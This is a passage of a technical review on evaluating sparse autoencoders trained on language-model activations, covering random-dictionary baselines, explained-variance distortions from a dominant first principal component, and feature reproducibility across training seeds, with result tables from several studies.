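Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. They trained on residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text and dictionaries with 32 directions per activation dimension. The isotropic version draws the directions uniformly from the unit sphere. The covariance-matched version draws them from a Gaussian with the covariance of 100,000 real activations and scales them to length one.

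The table shows the explained variance of BatchTopK SAEs. These SAEs keep only the largest latent activations across each batch of tokens, in this case an average of 160 per token.

| Model and layer | Estimate | Frozen, isotropic | Frozen, covariance-matched | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.41 | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.887 |
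| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.268 | 0.426 | 0.805 |

The estimate is within about 0.02 of both Gemma values and 0.03 too high for Llama. Chance overlap between the activations and a large set of random directions can therefore explain nearly all of a frozen isotropic decoder's score. For JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, the frozen isotropic decoders reached 0.457, 0.432 and 0.291.

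Fully trained SAEs explain two to three times as much variance as random dictionaries. Some of that difference may come from a dominant first principal component, which a trained SAE can capture with a single latent. But reconstruction distinguishes learned directions from random ones here when both use the same number of active latents.

### Why matching the covariance helps decoders and hurts encoders

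A covariance-matched decoder has more of its directions where the activations vary most, so the chosen directions overlap more with each activation. The gain in explained variance is limited because the leftover parts wᵢ are concentrated in the same high-variance dimensions and interfere with one another. By the formula, an isotropic dictionary would score 0.570 in about 1,200 dimensions instead of 2,304.

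In all three BatchTopK comparisons, matching the activations' covariance closed about 30 percent of the gap between the frozen isotropic decoder and the trained SAE. A decoder can therefore gain that part of the trained SAE's advantage without learning individual features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing the encoder at random values and training the decoder and the activation thresholds. Here matching the covariance lowered the explained variance in all six comparisons:

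| Model and layer | SAE type | Isotropic encoder | Covariance-matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.590 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.473 | 0.414 |

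Activations already vary most along the leading principal components. If the encoder directions also favour those components, the unequal variance counts twice and many latents measure nearly the same thing. With random isotropic directions, the typical correlation between two readings is 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues. With covariance-matched directions, the same formula applies, but PR is computed from the squared eigenvalues. For a power-law spectrum with α = 1 in 768 dimensions, switching from isotropic to covariance-matched directions lowers the participation ratio from 32 to 2.5 and raises the typical correlation from 0.18 to 0.63.

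The best random initialisation therefore depends on whether the SAE's encoder or decoder is frozen. Korznikov and colleagues use covariance matching for frozen decoders and isotropic directions for their other baselines. However, the covariance-matched JumpReLU decoder on Llama explained none of the variance, probably because training broke down.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them with random positive weights. Every feature was equally common in one version of the data, while in the other a feature's probability of being active ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. They counted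 a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent.

Korznikov and colleagues describe 67 percent as reasonably strong reconstruction. But the same calculation, with d = 100, m = 3,200 and k = 20, predicts about 62 percent for a random dictionary, and about 68 percent if the weights are refitted for each token. The three SAEs that failed to find the features therefore reconstructed the data about as well as random directions would. Comparing them with random dictionaries would have revealed the failure without knowing the true features.

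When features had unequal frequencies, all four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common. These percentages weight all features equally, whether they appear once in 16 samples or once in 300,000. If the recovered features are the most common ones, 7 to 9 percent of the features account for roughly 50 to 60 percent of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. Random directions would recover none, since the best chance match for a feature has a cosine of only about 0.33.

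The features in these data occur independently, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active latents, TopK had an average best cosine of 0.64 with the true features, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other architectures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs of five types, trained on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. Chanin matched each latent to a different feature, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the training setup matters as well as the architecture.

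TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other architectures.

### Interpretability, probing and causal editing

Korznikov and colleagues compared the trained and frozen SAEs on three more scores. They also added a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

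To compute a latent's auto-interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate the latent most and writes a description of it. A second copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing would score 0.5. Over 200 latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

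**Sparse probing** tests how well a few latents predict each of several concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each concept, the researcher picks the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone.

The RAVEL benchmark tests whether editing some latents changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone. For example, an edit to "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan while still saying its people speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the others.

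The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training seeds.

| SAE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
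| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues used a one-sided Welch t-test, with three seeds per group, to test whether the trained SAE scored significantly higher than each baseline. Five baselines, two SAE types and three layers gave 30 comparisons for each score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for causal editing. Most of the exceptions involved the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse in two of its six probing comparisons and none of its six editing comparisons. The fully frozen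 baselines were significantly worse in 39 of their 48 probing and editing comparisons. The paper reports no tests for probing with five latents, but the trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons.

Failing to find a significant difference with three seeds is weak evidence of equality. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one fixed SAE and found that two single runs of one-latent probing must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. The auto-interpretability results come from a single run with 200 latents. Chanin's scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 at that sample size, so a gap of 0.02 could also be noise.

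Outside layer 12 of Gemma, the baselines also come close to the trained SAEs on causal editing, but only because none of them edits much. An edit that changes nothing should average about 0.5, since it never alters the target fact but preserves all the others. The trained SAEs scored 0.527 and 0.533 on Llama and about 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma, while the Llama decoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Only the layer 12 scores are far enough from 0.5 to show a clear difference, with 0.72 for the trained SAEs and 0.55 to 0.59 for the fully frozen decoders.

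### Which half of the SAE a score depends on

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. Chanin demonstrated this on a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents. Chanin also compared the SAE with a fully random one whose threshold was set to give the same average number of active latents.

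| Score | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first two scores unchanged, so a frozen decoder can lower them only by affecting how the encoder trains. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAEs still have trained encoders. Their good probing scores therefore show that an encoder can learn useful latents even when the decoder's directions are random. This doesn't establish that random features perform like learned ones.

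For these two scores, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it falls further behind the original. The fully random SAE is well below the original on all three scores, so the benchmarks can detect a complete absence of learning. But its probing accuracy of 0.744 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Real activations for similar text tend to be close together, so even a random direction can separate some topics, and searching 16,384 of them will usually find a few that do.

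### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that comes close to trained SAEs on reconstruction, and the strongest baseline on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a test of "lazy training", the idea that SAEs reduce their loss through tiny adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of training, when most decoder directions still had cosine similarities near 0.8 with their starting values.

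A cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. A decoder direction at the limit has the form

v = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is its random starting direction and u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction in 2,304 dimensions, so training can give v a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature it chooses. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

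Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10^(−315) of lying within the permitted region around any starting direction. The bound is correct, but it concerns exact alignment, so it doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6, which is 29 standard deviations above chance.

Several partly aligned latents can also combine to match a feature more closely than any one of them does alone. Suppose five latents are partly aligned with the same feature and are active together with equal strength. Their learned parts sum to a vector of length 3, while their random parts partly cancel, leaving a vector of length about 1.8. The combined vector has a cosine of 0.86 with the feature, compared with at most 0.6 for any single latent.

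The paper's ablation supports this reading. It tightens the limit on how far the decoder can move in BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the fully frozen isotropic decoder as the endpoint.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
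| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing hardly depends on the constraint, but they compare only the three soft-frozen rows. Relative to the frozen decoder, letting each direction turn by just 0.31 of its length closes 62 percent of the gap in explained variance and raises causal editing from 0.562 to 0.681. Only one-latent probing shows no clear benefit.

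In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting point. One had a free decoder, two had soft-frozen decoders with minimum cosines of 0.80 and 0.90, and the other three had, respectively, a lower learning rate, half as many active latents and reshuffled text. Noël switched off single latents and measured how much the model's output changed. When each SAE was measured at the tokens where its own latent was most active, 7.6 percent of the variance in these effects came from latents behaving differently in different SAEs. When all six were measured at the same tokens, that share was indistinguishable from zero. Soft-freezing the decoder therefore did little to change which latents had large effects, among those active in all six SAEs at a common token. The comparison had no fully random dictionary, so it can't show how far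 a soft-frozen decoder is from a random one.

The soft-frozen result therefore shows that an SAE can score well without decoder directions that closely match individual features. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read each direction as one concept, but the result doesn't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version claims only that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and describes the work as a critique of evaluation methods. The evidence better supports this narrower claim. Chanin and Noël both cite the study and add relevant evidence, though neither tries to rebut it.

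Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, using the same data and settings and several seeds, and examining the gap on each score separately. Adding a fully random SAE would help, as would treating the soft-frozen decoder as a partly trained competitor.

### Matching the sparsity

A random dictionary needs the same sparsity as the SAE, and matching the average number of active latents may not be enough. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 latents, on retrieval tasks that include knowledge graphs and formal mathematics. The random encoder performed worse than the SAE, even with the same extra weight on rare latents.

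On average, the random encoder's codes had 122.6 active latents and the SAE's had 127.8. But the random encoder used one threshold for all its latents, and the activations were anisotropic. Half of its codes had no more than about 50 active latents, so a minority with very many must have raised the average. Another 11 percent of its latents never fired. Some of the random encoder's disadvantage could therefore come from the threshold. Chanin's random SAE also used a single threshold, where the original SAE had one per latent. Selecting the k largest latents for each token fixes how many are active per token, while setting a separate threshold for each latent can equalise how often they fire.

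### Reproducibility across training runs

High scores alone don't show that another SAE trained on the same activations would find the same features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can get high auto-interpretability scores even though their features don't recur across seeds. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares decoder similarity across seeds with a random-dictionary null. When compute was limited, the similarity could remain within 1.5 percent of that null even after reconstruction appeared to have converged.

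*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether matching features from two SAEs also have the same effect on a model's output. Li paired the features of SAEs trained from different seeds by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each pair, Li removed one feature from a vision model's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature.

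In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting did. This control confirms that chance matches don't pass, but high-dimensional geometry made that result almost inevitable. The best match for a given direction among 6,144 random ones in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13. Even with identical timing and the best possible strength, the squared difference at the edited layer would be 1 − 0.13², or 98 percent.

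In Li's second, more demanding control, the second SAE learns its directions from covariance-matched Gaussian noise, so it can learn only from the covariance. In one setting, none of 2,560 pairs passed, compared with 1,057 for SAEs trained on real activations. In another, one of 2,560 passed, compared with 1,790. Shared covariance is therefore not enough to make features recur with the same effect.

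Reconstruction separates these SAEs much less clearly, because Li's training penalises activity without fixing the number of active latents:

| Setting | SAE | Variance unexplained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Trained on real activations | 0.096 | 223 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Trained on matched noise | 0.106 | 819 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Frozen random decoder | 0.140 | 929 |
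| DINOv2, layer 11 | Trained on real activations | 0.045 | 76 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | Trained on matched noise | 0.074 | 376 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | Frozen random decoder | 0.107 | 389 |

In the SigLIP setting, the noise-trained SAE reconstructs held-out noise almost as well as the ordinary SAE reconstructs real activations, but it uses nearly four times as many latents. The difference between real activations and matched noise appears mainly in sparsity, and explained variance alone would miss most of it.

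The A/(1 + A) estimate is also inaccurate for these dense SAEs. For the DINOv2 SAE with a frozen decoder, it predicts an explained variance of 0.59, but the measured value is 0.89. This SAE has 389 active latents in 768 dimensions, so k is not small compared with d, and a trained encoder can choose combinations of latents whose errors cancel. For SAEs this dense, the reliable baseline is an SAE with a frozen decoder, trained on the same activations with the same number of active latents.

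## When one dominant direction distorts the scores

Explained variance compares an SAE's error with the total variance of the activations. If one direction holds nearly all of that variance, an SAE can score close to 100 percent by reconstructing that direction alone. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a reconstruction that copied the first principal component and used the mean in every other direction would explain 99.89 percent of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explain 99.96 percent, only 0.07 percentage points more.

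### Splitting the error along PC1

Write v₁ for the unit vector along PC1, w₁ for its share of the variance, and e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error. The error has one part along v₁ and another part e⊥ perpendicular to it, so

‖e‖² = (v₁·e)² + ‖e⊥‖².

The squared length of x − μ splits in the same way. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content.

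FVU_PC1 is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the variance in all other directions. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁).

The total FVU understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is PC1's share of the total variance. For Qwen on held-out text, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The SAEs' total FVU is only 0.00037, but they leave 33.0 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

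| Model | PC1 share | Total variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | FVU_content ÷ FVU_total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen has the best total score in the table and the worst reconstruction outside PC1, so total explained variance is a poor way to compare models or layers. For SAEs trained on the same model and tested on the same tokens, the factor is constant, so their order stays the same as long as they all reconstruct PC1 accurately, but the differences between them look tiny.

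Content FVU also needs a baseline. By the A/(1 + A) estimate, a random isotropic dictionary of the same size, applied after removing PC1, would leave about 87 percent of the remaining variance unexplained in Qwen and 67 percent in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan also rebuilt each activation from the 64 principal components, excluding PC1, that best fit it, which left 47 percent unexplained in Qwen and 36 percent in GPT-2. The SAEs' content FVU was well below both baselines.

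The ratio of content FVU to total FVU varies widely among published SAEs, largely because of preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, which stops a few extreme tokens from dominating. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. The median ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme tokens before training, and removing them before evaluation as well lowers the ratio to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

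### Important latents that do not recur

PC1 also distorts rankings of individual latents. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B, four Pythia models, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 64 latents active per token. For most models, they trained three to five SAEs with different random seeds. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's next-token loss increased.

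Under one criterion, a latent counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction in an SAE trained from another seed. Using the same threshold, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30 percent of their latents.

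In all seven models with a PC1 share of at least 93 percent, the 50 latents most important to the model recurred across runs less often than the dictionary as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In both Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, the top 50 recurred more often than the whole dictionary, at 87 and 92 percent against 58 percent.

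The problem affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60 percent recur, compared with 47 percent across the whole dictionary. Over all latents, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation in every model. But researchers often use only the top of such a ranking, for example to choose latents for a circuit.

This also explains an apparent conflict with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which reports that reproducible latents carry most of the signal in GPT-2. That study removed random samples of latents, which would rarely include the top few dozen. Its SAEs also explained only 89 percent of the variance. PC1 alone accounts for more than that in the raw activations of GPT-2's middle layer, so PC1 was probably much less dominant in the study's data.

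### How several directions can rebuild one

The TopK rule limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. Suppose an activation has a component of size a along v₁. A single latent with decoder direction v₁ can rebuild it, but so can two latents with directions

d₁ = cos θ v₁ + sin θ u

d₂ = cos θ v₁ − sin θ u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v₁. If both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a v₁. This works for every choice of u and every angle θ below 90 degrees, and the TopK loss is the same for all of them. SAEs with different seeds can therefore rebuild PC1 from different sets of directions. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents tiles.

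Each latent in the pair looks important when removed alone, because the other latent's component along u is then no longer cancelled. When cos θ = 0.2, removing one latent gives a squared error of a²/(4 cos² θ) = 6.25a², of which 6a² lies outside PC1. Removing both loses the PC1 component and gives a squared error of just a².

Delisle and Tan grouped the latents by alignment, the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1. Latents with alignment below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate. The tiles began at an alignment of 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and at most 2.6 percent of them recurred. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles. These made up about 1 percent of its active dictionary, but their share of total importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the latents.

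Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two latents with an alignment above 0.6, and these recurred in every run. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a similar pattern in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where two latents with nearly opposite directions reconstruct most of PC1. An SAE needs two latents to represent both signs of PC1 because a latent's value cannot be negative.

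To test the role of cancellation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and 71 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the measured importance therefore does not come from losing PC1.

Some of the instability depends on using zero as the replacement value. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other correction, but only 27.5 percent did in Pythia-1.4B.

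### Penalising large activations

The two-latent solution needs a total activation of a/cos θ, compared with a for a single aligned latent. When cos θ = 0.2, a penalty on total activation is five times as large for the two-latent solution. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, β Σ|aᵢ|, to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each value of β.

| β | Top-50 sharing | Active latents | Content FVU | Partly aligned latents | Share of these that recur |
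|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 0.139 | 65 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 0.139 | 97 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 0.139 | 461 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 0.139 | 1,307 | 72% |

The penalty made the important latents reproducible with almost no loss of sparsity or reconstruction quality. With the penalty, training from different seeds produced similar partly aligned latents, whereas the two-latent example would suggest that a single aligned latent replaces the tiles. The number of partly aligned latents (alignment between 0.01 and 0.3) rose twentyfold, and they still made up 73 percent of the top 50. A shared PC1 component does not explain the similarity, because the mean cosine between matched top-50 latents rose from 0.17 to 0.83 even after Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from both directions.

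They also tried initializing one decoder direction to PC1 and then training it normally. In ten GPT-2 runs, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5 to 68 percent, but content FVU worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. Doubling the dictionary size still left 64 tiles, so a lack of latents does not cause the tiling.

The type of SAE matters for the same reason. The next table gives top-50 sharing, in percent, for SAEs with roughly 50 to 75 active latents per token. A Gated SAE uses separate parameters to decide whether a latent is active and to set its value. For this table, Delisle and Tan ranked a preselected group of 1,500 latents, so the TopK figures differ somewhat from those in the main experiment.

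| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

Only the standard ReLU SAE directly penalises the size of the values used in the reconstruction, and its top latents recur in every model. The usual Gated SAE penalty does not train the parameters that set only the size. On GPT-2, adding a size penalty with β = 0.1 raised the Gated SAE's sharing from 11 to 92 percent. Sharing was 89 percent when the penalty trained only the size parameters, and 10 percent when it trained only the encoder weights used for both the gate and the size.

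Switching from a TopK SAE to a ReLU SAE can reduce the variance explained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the ReLU SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in GPT-2 with 62 active latents, while a TopK SAE explained 89 percent with 64. Adding a small penalty to TopK instead avoids this reduction, at least in GPT-2.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main correction takes PC1 out of the SAE's job altogether:

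1. Compute the mean μ and the PC1 direction v₁ from the training activations.
2. For each activation, record the PC1 coefficient c = v₁·(x − μ).
3. Train the SAE on what remains, x − μ − c v₁.
4. Before passing the reconstruction to the language model, add back μ and c v₁.
5. Report content FVU on held-out text, along with w₁ and the total FVU.

For an existing SAE, a simpler option is to rank only the latents whose alignment with PC1 is below 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of latents and needs no retraining. In a small model, some of the excluded latents are unrelated to PC1, since about 0.6 percent of random directions in 768 dimensions would exceed the cutoff by chance.

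The table shows what percentage of latents recur under each method.

| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, tiles excluded | Top 50, PC1 removed | All latents, standard | All latents, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
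| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing in the affected models to between 73 and 99.5 percent, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent. The correction therefore changes which latents appear important, but roughly a third to a half of all latents still do not recur. In the vision model DINOv2, dictionary-wide sharing fell from 29 to 17 percent.

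A natural control for this correction is to remove a random direction instead of PC1. Delisle and Tan ran this control with crosscoders, which are SAEs that encode two sets of activations together. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised top-50 sharing from about 3 percent to between 83 and 93 percent, while removing a random direction left it between 1 and 3 percent.

Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved. Content FVU fell by 34 percent in Qwen, from 0.330 to 0.218, but by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. The increase in Qwen's loss from replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction shrank by 44 percent. The extra PC1 coefficient explains little of Qwen's gain, because an SAE with 63 active latents plus that coefficient kept 99 percent of it. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, the same setup kept 68 to 80 percent of the gain.

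The gain probably comes from latents that are no longer needed to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, 27 still did in the Qwen SAE, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, which may be why Qwen gained so much more.

The corrected rankings were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour, except in Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their values from one sentence to another whose subject differed in number, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen never switched. Excluding the tiles raised their success rates to 9, 32 and 4 percent respectively, and removing PC1 before training gave 7,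 38 and 2 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64 or 65 percent with every ranking.

Other scores changed less consistently. Automatically written descriptions of the top 100 latents became better at predicting when those latents were active in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average sparse-probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

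### One component or full whitening

Removing PC1 leaves the relative variances of the other directions unchanged, while full whitening makes the variances of all directions equal. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) applies full whitening before training.

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with removing the first principal component (PC1), using the same number of coefficients for both. In Qwen, whitening lowered content FVU (fraction of variance unexplained) by 39 percent, and removing PC1 lowered it by 38 percent. Total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard value with whitening but fell when they removed PC1, so total and content FVU can rank two methods in opposite orders.

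However, the whitening in this test was incomplete. To avoid dividing by tiny variances, Delisle and Tan added 0.0001 times PC1's variance to every eigenvalue. In Qwen, that constant is about 300 times the average variance along the other axes, so the procedure mostly shrank PC1 and kept the other axes in proportion to one another. Similar results from the two methods are therefore unsurprising, and we can learn little from them about full whitening.

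Removing one component is enough for these scores if no other axis dominates what remains. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the second component holds only about 9 percent of the variance outside PC1, so removing it too would change the FVU by a factor of 1.1. Removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing in this model from 4 to 86 percent, and removing between 2 and 50 components gave 74 to 90 percent. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11 percent of the variance, sharing was already 96 percent, and removing PC1 did not improve it.

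The remaining activations are still anisotropic, so removing PC1 does not replace a covariance-matched null or whitening.

Dropping extreme tokens from the training data also reduces PC1's dominance, but the resulting SAE cannot handle those tokens. Qwen's loss was 2.87 with such an SAE, compared with 2.50 with a standard SAE and 2.47 with PC1 removed and added back.

### Why PC1 has to go back in

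PC1 contains little information about what a text means. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion from GPT-2's activations. Their average accuracy was 80 percent with or without PC1, and 38 percent with PC1 alone.

The models nevertheless depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coefficient at its overall mean, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2. Fixing the coefficient of a random direction in the same way changed the loss by about 0.01 or less in these models.

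Using the average coefficient for each token position instead of the overall mean restored the loss almost completely in Llama and GPT-2. These models seem to depend on a particular value at the first position, almost regardless of the text. In Qwen, which also has massive activations at other positions, the loss was still 4.44.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B by editing individual coordinates. Setting at most four massive activations to zero in one layer destroyed the model's ability to predict text, while setting them to their usual values left its perplexity at 5.47. They concluded that massive activations act as constant biases, which the model needs even though they carry almost no information about the input.

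## Testing causal effect with random perturbations

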